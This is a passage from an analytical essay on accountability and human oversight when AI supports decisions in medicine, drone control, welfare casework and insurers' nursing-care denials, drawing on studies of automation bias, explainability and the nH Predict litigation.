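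The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a modest loss of skill would be compatible with both. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The studies measured different things, though. The Norwegian trial also provides little evidence on whether beginners lose skill, since three of its seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the research on the question inconsistent, which seems right. Hospitals have reason to measure how doctors perform without AI, but nobody has yet shown that AI makes doctors worse in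 general.

### Four proposals for protecting competence and values

Buijsman and colleagues think designers can prevent much of the damage by changing how people work with a system, even if the system stays opaque. They make four main proposals.

**Warnings for unusual inputs.** AI systems tend to be less reliable on cases unlike those they were trained on, and software can detect such cases. The heart-sounds AI came with a description of its training data, which showed that the recordings were from people aged 21 or younger, so software could warn the doctor when a patient is 70. A warning could also mention facts that the system doesn't take into account. NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether patients asking for opioids may be addicted, uses their whole purchase history, which can include painkillers for a pet. A note that a vet wrote the prescription would give the doctor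 a reason to give the score less weight.

Buijsman and colleagues admit that they lack evidence for these warnings, and the heart-sounds study suggests that a warning about unusual inputs would not have helped a physician whose AI was malfunctioning on ordinary ones. The study's recordings all came from one collection, and the AI's errors were not related to unusual patients.

**Independent roles for the human and the AI.** People do badly when their main job is to correct a system that seldom fails. In one study, consultants whose reports began as an AI draft solved problems 23% less well than those who did the writing themselves. Buijsman and colleagues would rather give the human a whole task of her own. Their best example is a Swedish study of breast screening by Dembrower and colleagues, in which a radiologist and an AI read the mammograms independently, in place of the usual two radiologists.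 If either found something suspicious, the woman went for further tests. This arrangement saved work and found more cancers.

Some evidence supports keeping the physician's reading separate from the AI's, so that the physician can't take the absence of an AI prompt as reassurance. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

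The Swedish MASAI trial, the largest in this area, randomised more than 105,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Sánchez adds that the AI flagged suspicious areas for the radiologists to inspect.

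The results were still good. Radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with double reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reported fewer interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, but the confidence interval for their ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the 12% reduction could be due to chance. The trial does give good grounds for thinking that the new method did not miss appreciably more cancers.

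MASAI shows that patients can benefit even when a physician isn't fully independent of an AI. But relying on the AI changes what she can answer for. If a woman with an AI risk score of 3 has a cancer that her only reader missed, the radiologist can explain how she read the image, but whoever chose the cut-off for a second reading has to explain why nobody else read it.

**Training without the tool.** Where people and AI have to work on the same task, Buijsman and colleagues suggest that users regularly do it alone, as pilots practise flying by hand. They know of no results on whether this helps people notice failures. A study of surgical training is mildly encouraging about the skill itself. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised robot-assisted stitching of kidney wounds, some with an AI displaying the path an expert would take. In three sessions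 without the guidance, those who had trained with it still did better than the others. But the study was of beginners learning a movement, so it doesn't show whether an experienced doctor will keep practising a judgement that a machine usually makes for her.

Teaching people about AI seems to be a poor substitute for practice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received advice containing deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it didn't fully protect the physicians from the errors.

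**Well-placed friction.** The last proposal is to slow people down at moments when they ought to reflect. Buijsman and colleagues hope an interruption will help users notice when a system is shifting their values, as Hallie's filter might. Asking physicians to judge before they see the AI's answer is also a form of friction, but in the heart-sounds study it didn't help them catch errors. Schlicker and colleagues think it may still preserve skill, which their experiment couldn't measure.

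Asking physicians to give a reason for changing their first answer might have worked better. They had to commit to that answer, but as far as the published procedure shows, they could abandon it without saying why. Having to give a reason would have slowed them down at the point where correct answers were being lost. None of these studies tried this.

The hospital could also use physicians' first answers to detect when the AI becomes less reliable. On the invented figures above, disagreement with the AI would rise from 26% to 44% as soon as its accuracy fell to 60%. One physician would see about two extra disagreements in ten cases. A hospital that pooled a thousand first answers would see about 180, and could stop using the AI while it investigated whether the AI or the physicians were wrong. Sánchez proposes monitoring disagreement in this way but says the idea still needs testing.

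### Would an explanation restore responsibility?

None of these proposals tells the physician why the AI called a particular heart abnormal. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that she often can't be responsible for her decision unless she knows. By responsibility they mean being open to fitting blame or praise. Their argument has four steps:

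1. When an AI-supported decision wrongs someone, there should be a person who can fittingly take the blame, because the prospect of blame makes people more careful and because the wronged person deserves it.
2. Developers and buyers often can't foresee a particular wrong output, so a person has to make the final decision in each case.
3. That person is responsible for a wrong only if she could have known that she was committing it.
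4. An explanation of the system's recommendation often puts her in a position to know.

The third step relies on the fact that one action can be described in several ways. In the paper's example, a hiring manager, Herbert, rejects April, a Black applicant, on the recommendation of an accredited but biased system. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her, so he is responsible for the rejection and not for the discrimination. If he learned that the recommendation depended on her college, hobbies and postcode, he would have grounds for suspicion.

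Baum and colleagues then suppose that Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three, but the system hasn't. The system may be biased, or it may have found that people with April's excellent qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't compare his reasons with the system's, so his decision is arbitrary either way. They conclude that unexplained advice is pointless when the user already agrees with it, and undermines the user's responsibility when they don't.

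That conclusion doesn't always hold for agreement, since a second opinion that matches one's own can be a good reason to stop looking. It may not always hold for disagreement either, because a user could go by the system's track record, and Baum and colleagues accept that this sometimes works. The physicians who judged first were in Herbert's position, and they had a track record of 96% to go by, but it no longer matched how the system worked. Deferring was sensible in the first block and a mistake in the last, and they had no good way to tell the two situations apart.

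Baum and colleagues want an explanation to give the considerations that actually led to the recommendation, even if those considerations were mistaken. For a heart sound, the explanation might be that the recording contains a noise between the first and second beats. The physician could replay that half-second and listen for the noise. If she heard only a stethoscope rubbing on skin, she would have a reason to overrule the AI, and she could later give that reason to the patient.

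Current explanation techniques seldom provide anything as useful. Buijsman and colleagues review experiments in which explanations did not make people more likely to reject wrong outputs or accept right ones, or better at predicting what a system would do with a new case. Sánchez notes that many explanations are approximations that a second program computes after the output is produced. Two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output, and a persuasive explanation may increase trust without making the user better at spotting errors. Baum and colleagues exclude made-up reasons from the start, so these results count more against today's tools than against their argument, but a hospital still can't make its physicians responsible by buying one of those tools.

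Checking an AI's answer also has to be easier than working one out from scratch. Sánchez thinks this may explain why AI helps doctors find polyps and tumours but has done less for open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can look at a flagged area in seconds, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why the physicians benefited so little from access.

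Baum and colleagues accept a version of the grounding claim, since they hold that a person who couldn't have known what she was doing isn't to blame for it. But they want Herbert to have an explanation because April is entitled to have somebody to blame. She has that entitlement before Herbert understands the system at all, and it is the premise that the argument for protecting autonomy lacked at the start. So their argument for explanations fits the reverse claim.

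### Who answers for a missed murmur

Nobody had to answer for their judgments of the heart sounds, because no patients depended on them. In a clinic, a physician who changed "abnormal" to "normal" on the AI's advice might later face a patient with an untreated heart defect. Langer (2026) reports an interdisciplinary seminar's view that effective oversight depends on, among other things, causal power and epistemic access, which correspond closely to the control and epistemic conditions. The physician had causal power, since she could have kept her original answer without penalty. She could also interpret the sound, but she had no way of knowing that the AI had begun to fail.

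The physician still owes the patient an account, for the same reason as the lorry driver. It would be uncomfortable to give, because she heard the murmur but deferred to the machine. Her account is still better than Ruth's, since she had been told that the machine was right 96% of the time. But unlike Maya, she had no results from which she could tell when to stop relying on it. It would be unfair to blame her heavily if the hospital had those results and didn't share them, or could have collected them and didn't.

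Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability, because they can monitor a system across many patients. Hundreds of American hospitals, for example, used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw these alerts one patient at a time, so even careful work at the bedside would not have revealed the overall rate of false alerts.

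According to Sánchez, malpractice law puts most of the pressure on physicians. It judges them by customary practice, but there is no settled custom yet for using AI. They may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. In a September 2026 opinion article cited by Sánchez, Sokol writes that the body that handles negligence claims for the English health service has received its first cases in which AI may have played a part.

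Sokol advises clinicians to have a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation other than the fact that the system produced it, and to write that reason down. Including acceptance is important because if a hospital asked for reasons only from physicians who overruled the AI, agreeing would become the easier choice on a busy day, and the records would omit the cases in which a physician had changed a correct answer to match the AI's.

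## Drone overseers with fewer options to choose from

A physician who doubts an AI's reading of a heart sound can overrule it. Some systems make overruling harder by removing options before the person chooses, as the benefits software did when it dropped the button for requesting another document from its form. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel for an accident when an AI has narrowed their choices.

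### Ten emergencies

The 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone that flew by itself. After 30 seconds the drone ran into a problem, such as strong wind, a failing battery or a tree ahead. An alarm sounded and the display highlighted the relevant sensor readings. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

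A simulated AI let some participants choose from all six actions. For others, it greyed out all but four, two or one, and the number of options stayed the same for each participant throughout. In each of the first nine emergencies, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. After each decision, participants wrote down their reasons and learned whether the drone had survived.

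In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. The researchers did this so they could ask every participant about their responsibility for a crash, as Faas, Bergs and colleagues explain in *Give Me a Choice* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment. Otherwise, people with one option might never have crashed, because their only button would always have been the right one.

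Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. Those with one option felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about why it happened. There were no significant differences among those with two, four or six options.

People with one option also decided faster and more accurately. Their accuracy is hardly surprising, since they only had to press the one available button. People with two options did not do significantly better than people with six, which is more surprising because a blind guess would be right half the time instead of one time in six. This is probably because the researchers had kept the wrong options that people chose most often in an earlier study, so participants with two options still faced the most tempting mistake.

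Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. People with no real choice felt less responsible, but they didn't hold the developer more responsible, even though its system had taken their options away. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI's responsibility either, but the results include a significant difference in those ratings between the groups with one and six options.

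### Feeling responsible and being responsible

These ratings measure how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. People can feel guilty about an accident they couldn't have prevented, or feel nothing after causing one through carelessness. In the tenth emergency, no button could save the drone, so by the control condition, no participant was responsible for failing to save it. Yet participants with six buttons felt more responsible than those with one.

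The groups had different histories as well as different numbers of options, so the results don't show that the appearance of choice is enough to make people feel responsible. Estimates in *Give Me a Choice* suggest that people with several options made the right decision between about a third and 70% of the time, depending on the round and the number of options. By the end, most of them had probably crashed several drones through their own mistakes, and may have assumed that the last crash was their fault too. People with one option had usually pressed the only button and watched it work nine times in a row. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same record of success and varying the number of options only in the final emergency.

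Participants with one option also felt less autonomous, and the gap widened over the ten rounds. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous decided more accurately, by about five percentage points for each extra point on the autonomy scale. Faas and colleagues take this as evidence that autonomy can help performance. However, participants had been learning whether their decisions worked, so success may instead have made them feel more autonomous.

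The experiment has other limits. No real drone could hurt anyone, and the participants presumably knew little about flying one. They also faced ten emergencies in a row, which is very different from a long shift in which almost nothing happens. The researchers asked about the overseer, the AI and its developer, but not about the company that gave the overseer the job. Participants gave the AI about as much responsibility as the developer, and Faas and colleagues worry that they were treating it as a moral agent. But the wording of the questions matters here, because people also say that ice on the road was responsible for a crash without thinking that the ice did anything wrong.

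The most important gap for accountability is that the AI never removed an action that would have saved the drone. It kept the right action in the first nine emergencies, and in the tenth there was no right action. The caseworker who needed the missing button was worse off, because her software had removed the option that might have prevented the mistake. We don't know how responsible people would feel in her position, particularly if they later found out what the system had removed.

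### Pseudo-choices and effective oversight

In the tenth emergency, participants faced a pseudo-choice, meaning that none of their options could improve the outcome. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) use the term "pseudo-options" for ways of intervening that only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a broken stop button or intervening in a workplace that ignores the overseer by default. They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line for no reason. A caseworker's refusal to suspend a payment is unattractive if she has to justify every refusal to her manager, but it is a pseudo-option if the software suspends the payment whatever she presses.

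The number of buttons an overseer has is a poor measure of her control, because a person with only one button may still have a real decision to make. In the first nine emergencies, pressing the one button saved the drone and rejecting it meant a crash. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this is because rejecting was probably a pseudo-choice that could not resolve the situation. But if a drone were about to fall on a crowd and an overseer refused to press the one button that would save it, we would surely hold her responsible.

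Sterz and colleagues propose that people overseeing an AI system are effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about their situation, including what the risk is and what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on any available course of action and carry it out.
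- **Fitting intentions:** they want to do the job properly.

On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, whether or not they want to. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He is fully responsible for what he does but useless as a safeguard. Conversely, a conscientious person whose job is to watch a fleet of self-driving vehicles lacks self-control in the relevant sense if the work is so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.

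Intentions can also conflict when the same person makes the decisions and oversees the system. A hiring manager may have to invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the ranking. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may be unable to keep out people with bad intentions, but can make good intentions more likely by making the job satisfying. The drone experiment gives some reason to take this seriously, because after about ten minutes of interaction, people with one option found the task less meaningful than people with two or six, although they were no less motivated.

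Sterz and colleagues accept a version of the grounding claim, because they think nobody is morally responsible without knowledge and control. But they derive their conditions from the main purpose of oversight, which they argue is to reduce risk. An organisation that wants effective oversight therefore has to put its overseers in a position where they would be responsible. This argument has the same structure as the reverse claim.

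Their conditions don't settle who must explain a crash to someone it injured. By Kiener's test, the overseer in the tenth emergency would owe that person an explanation only if she had contributed to the harm. She would have contributed if she steered the drone left and it hit someone there, but probably not if her button had no effect. Even then, her employer could still require a report from her. Whoever decided to give her only useless buttons would have much more to explain.

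### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, the public often blames the overseer first. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Unlike ordinary scapegoating, this can happen without anyone intending it, because the way an organisation builds and certifies a system can push the blame towards the operator.

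One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Managers had known about problems with the filters that started the accident, and had saved time and money on testing the valves. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

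The crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, shows how misleading a failure signal can be. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly began to lower the nose, the reading became valid again and the stall warning returned. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing with his stick. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' failure to understand the situation, although the official French report also discussed the system's feedback and the crew's training.

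Elish thinks the rules for certifying autopilots made this focus more likely. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Nobody certifies how well the human and the software work together, so if the software meets its standard and the plane still crashes, only the pilot is left to blame.

The pilots did make a fatal mistake, and the operators did shut off the pumps, but Elish objects to treating their mistakes as the whole explanation. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, for instance, the safety driver may have been watching a television programme instead of the road. But the software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Days after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out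 charges against the driver. Elish's evidence concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and she says she isn't assessing legal liability.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands too quickly. The screen indicated that the machine had not delivered a dose, so some technicians gave another. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The early headlines about Three Mile Island and the Uber crash appeared before anyone had traced the fault in those accidents.

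An inquiry can question operators without making them a moral crumple zone. If it asked the operators at Three Mile Island why they shut off the pumps, they could explain what their instruments had shown, and the inquiry would have a reason to question the people who designed the control room. The danger is that the questions stop at the operators. The drone experiment suggests that if a row of useless buttons can make overseers feel responsible, they may accept the blame and never ask who chose the buttons.

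### Measuring the human share

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) offer a way to quantify how limited an operator's control was. They distinguish role responsibility (the duties someone has been given) from causal responsibility (what the person actually contributes to the outcome). A caseworker may have full role responsibility but very little causal responsibility.

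Their measure uses entropy, which is the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Suppose you are trying to predict whether a caseworker will suspend a payment. If *X* is her decision and *p* is the probability of each possible decision, your uncertainty in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p

Now suppose that you see the system's recommendation, *Y*, before you guess. Your remaining uncertainty is H(X|Y). The human share of responsibility is the fraction that remains:

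Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The share is 1 if the recommendation tells you nothing about what she will do, and 0 if it tells you everything. (The paper also writes the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X), but this must be a misprint for H(X,Y) − H(Y).)

Suppose that the system recommends suspension for half of the claims and payment for the other half, and that the caseworker departs from each kind of recommendation 5% of the time. Overall she still suspends half of the claims, so without the recommendation your uncertainty is exactly 1 bit. Once you have seen it, you know that she will follow it with a probability of 0.95. The remaining uncertainty is

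−(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

Her share is therefore about 0.29. If she departed from the recommendation only 0.5% of the time, it would be about 0.05.

Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students, who judged whether factory items were defective from the length of a rectangle on a screen. A red or green light showed how a system had classified each item. The researchers varied how well the students and the system could tell defective items from good ones. Working alone, a weak judge would get 69% of the items right at best, and a strong one 87%. The table compares the share students would have had with the best possible use of the system with the share they actually had.

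| Student | System | Share with best use | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The weak students with a strong system contributed almost four times as much to the decisions as they should have, which made the decisions worse. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light.

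A strong system can also leave people with a large share if its designers' priorities differ from theirs. In a second experiment, with 30 weak students, one version of the strong system almost never missed a defective item but flagged 65% of the good ones. The students' share was 85% with this version and 43% with one that weighed the two kinds of error as they did. A fraud detector that flags nearly everyone would similarly leave a caseworker to do most of the sorting.

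In these experiments, students' sense of their own contribution closely followed the measured share. This result is more encouraging than the one from the drones, perhaps because the students made 100 decisions with each system and could see how much it helped.

### Making a difference without using judgement

The measure has a serious weakness as a guide to autonomy. One caseworker might read every file closely, while another accepts whatever the system recommends but presses the wrong button 5% of the time. If the system is very good, the careful caseworker might find a reason to depart from it in only one file in 200. Her share would then be 0.05, and her careless colleague's would be 0.29. A third caseworker who did the opposite of every recommendation would have a share of zero, because her decisions would be perfectly predictable from the recommendations. Ruth and Maya would also have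 shares of zero if they always followed the system, although only Maya can explain why she trusts it.

The measure depends only on how decisions and recommendations vary together. It leaves out why the person agreed and what she would have done if the file had been different. The careful caseworker would have refused a bad recommendation, which is close to what Fischer and Ravizza mean by guidance control. Her colleague's slips affect claimants but have nothing to do with the colleague's judgement or values.

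Douer and Meyer could fairly reply that they claimed to measure only causal contribution, not autonomy. They also say that the measure is an average over many decisions and can't determine a person's responsibility for a single past event. But they suggest that it could help in legal procedures, where the objection matters. A court that treated a low causal share as an excuse would excuse the careful caseworker more readily than the careless one. It would also expect less explanation from her each time the supplier improved the software, even though a claimant whose money she wrongly stopped would be owed as much explanation as before.

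A low share is still a useful warning to an office that claims its staff check every case. The office could test whether staff who agree with the recommendations have checked them or stopped reading by adding invented files with deliberately wrong recommendations. The careful caseworker should reject most of these, while her colleague would still reject about 5%.

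## Care denials built on a predicted discharge date

A caseworker offers little protection, even if she reads every file, when she could lose her job for acting on what she finds. Former staff of naviHealth, a company that manages nursing care for American health insurers, say they worked under that kind of threat. NaviHealth's clients sell Medicare Advantage plans, the private, taxpayer-funded alternative to Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Patients who leave hospital after a fall or a stroke often need weeks in a nursing home, and naviHealth reviews whether their plans should keep paying. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020.

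### From an estimate to the end of payment

The company's software, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will stay. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, described how it works in a series based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis and other illnesses, then answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar people among 6 million earlier patients and projects a length of stay and a discharge date.

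The estimate is based on how long similar patients stayed, but under Medicare's rules, coverage depends on whether this patient still needs skilled care every day. Even when the estimate is good on average, a patient who recovers slowly may still need that care after the predicted date. Past patients may also have gone home early because they had family there or could no longer pay. naviHealth could not point Ross and Herman to any peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy. Several former employees nevertheless found it helpful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, and objected only to how their managers used it.

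In June 2019, Frances Walter, who was 85, was in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. An algorithm called nH Predict estimated that she could leave after 16.6 days. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate when asserting that she had recovered enough for her coverage to end. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes recorded pain at the top of the scale. She lived alone and could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. She spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, to continue her treatment. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of care. Ross says in Marketplace's *When a senior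 is ill can an algorithm decide length of care* that only about 0.2% of people in this position appeal and get such a result.

Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, so her case isn't evidence of how UnitedHealth used the tool. Dolores Millam's later case is more relevant because she had a UnitedHealthcare plan. She broke her leg in the summer of 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. On a Friday afternoon a few days after the predicted discharge date, she received notice that payment had ended, although staff were still moving her with a hoist. She lost two appeals, one to an outside reviewer, and ran up a bill of almost $40,000 before a judge ruled that the insurer should pay all of it.

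### A target of one per cent

According to documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and lowered the limit to less than 1% for 2023. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 target was for them to use fewer than 101.

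One case manager had 27 patients. The software projected 17 days for one of them, a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder and heart failure. If all 27 had the same projection, the total would be 459 days, and a 1% target would leave fewer than five spare days for the whole group. One patient who caught pneumonia could use them up, unless others went home early.

Perfect judgement would not reliably meet such a target either. Suppose that the projections are right on average, but that the stay each patient really needs varies around the projection, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of seven days (an invented figure). For a group of 27, the average then varies with a standard deviation of

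7 / √27 ≈ 1.35 days

The 1% target allows an average overrun of only 0.17 days. If the average overrun is roughly normally distributed, a case manager who gave all her patients exactly the care they needed would miss this target about 45% of the time, and the older 3% target about 35% of the time. In those cases, she could meet the target only by cutting somebody's care short.

A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the target was one of several measures, that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it, and that the company did not apply it to individual patients. Former case managers said their supervisors were fixated on it. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so it is unclear whether she would have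 been fired for missing the target alone. She said managers also counted her patients' appeals and told her there were too many.

Whatever the exact penalty, the target encouraged case managers to shorten care and never to extend it, because each extra day made their figures worse. Refusing a day improved their figures even when the refusal was wrong.

The two sides also disagree about how much power case managers had. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls them care coordinators and says they may approve continued care but may not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether the plan covers a patient's care, the case goes to a medical director, a licensed physician who individually reviews the patient's clinical information. The company has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. The former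 employees say case managers had to ask for more days and usually didn't get them, but they describe earlier years, and practice may have changed since. The disagreement matters for the control condition because a coordinator who can extend a stay herself has far more control than one who can only ask.

### Seeing the mistake and going along with it

The physicians who followed a failing AI on heart sounds showed automation bias, or at least couldn't tell when the AI was wrong, but some of naviHealth's case managers could. In internal messages from 2021, these case managers complained that the company was ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. They had marked these patients as not ready to leave, and physician reviewers had overruled them.

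A case manager looking at a patient on a drip has the kind of failure signal that Buijsman and colleagues find missing from most AI systems, so better warnings or more training would tell her what she already knows. Lynch said that she had come to see herself as a moneymaker for the company instead of an advocate for patients, which shows that the company had not changed her values without her noticing. The case managers were competent and knew what they cared about, but following their own judgement put their jobs at risk.

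Sterz and colleagues, writing on human oversight, distinguish unattractive options from pseudo-options. Asking for more days was an unattractive option, because it sometimes worked. But if reviewers refuse nearly every request, a sensible employee stops making them, and in the company's records she then appears to agree with the algorithm. An auditor who counted how often staff departed from the algorithm could easily conclude that they trusted it when they were afraid to depart from it.

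The medical directors' reasons are less clear. A supervisor told staff that one physician who kept overturning their recommendations wasn't necessarily reading everything they wrote. A senior manager said the company was unaware of this complaint and trained its physicians to read all the documents. A physician who denies care without reading the notes may trust the algorithm too much, have too many cases, or want to please an employer. The target that Ross and Herman found was for case managers, so it doesn't show which of these explanations applies to the physicians.

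Doctors who use NarxCare, the opioid-risk system, face a vaguer threat. They risk being flagged themselves if they prescribe beyond what the system advises. Refusing is safer for the doctor but leaves the patient's pain untreated. Even with a note explaining that some of the painkillers were for a pet, a doctor might worry that whoever later examined her prescribing would see only the score. naviHealth could have withdrawn its target at any time, but a hospital can't remove the threat to its doctors on its own, because it comes partly from outside the hospital.

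### What regulators, senators and the court have found

American law required individual assessment long before nH Predict existed. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge held that nursing home patients have a right to a decision based on the facts of their own case, and that Medicare's administrators can't deny claims using unauthorised blanket rules. Federal inspectors who examined denials from 2019 found that private insurers repeatedly went beyond Medicare's rules. From January 2024, the federal Medicare agency required insurers to base decisions on the individual's circumstances and not on software that ignores them. It told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay, but that they can't end payment based on the prediction alone and a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

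That rule limits what insurers may base a denial on, but by itself it doesn't stop an employer from rating clinicians by how closely their patients' stays match the predicted length. A physician could reassess every patient, as the rule requires, and still know which decision the company would prefer.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites an October 2024 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because until November 2023 naviHealth also had rules that sent certain requests, including those from most permanent nursing home residents, straight to its physicians. Staff told STAT that the physicians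 nearly always refused these requests. The company disputed this and said that the cases were complex enough to need a doctor.

The court's order comes from *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit that patients and families filed in November 2023. Lokken was a Wisconsin man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth admits that it did not cover the care he received after its denial, but denies liability. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, the plaintiffs claim that reviewers have to follow nH Predict and lack the autonomy to judge claims on their merits. According to Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026), they also allege that UnitedHealth knows the model has a 90% error rate. No court has made that finding, and even a very high success rate on appeal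 would not establish the error rate, since few patients appeal and those who do may have the strongest cases.

Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several of the plaintiffs' claims, but he let them continue with claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The remaining question is whether the company followed those documents when it allegedly used AI.

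In March 2026, a magistrate judge rejected UnitedHealth's attempt to limit the inquiry mainly to the physicians who had reviewed the named patients' claims. She ordered the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated and paid its care coordinators and medical directors, how its AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. The company must also disclose whether the tool was designed to replace physicians' decisions, but it may withhold the source code. The inquiry therefore extends to the people who set the operator's incentives. Inquiries that begin with the operator often go no further, which is how a moral crumple zone forms.

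The court has not decided any of this. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, notes that the court has not certified a class, which the plaintiffs need to sue on behalf of other members. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, shows no ruling on whether nH Predict or a physician made the decisions.

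### Agency laundering

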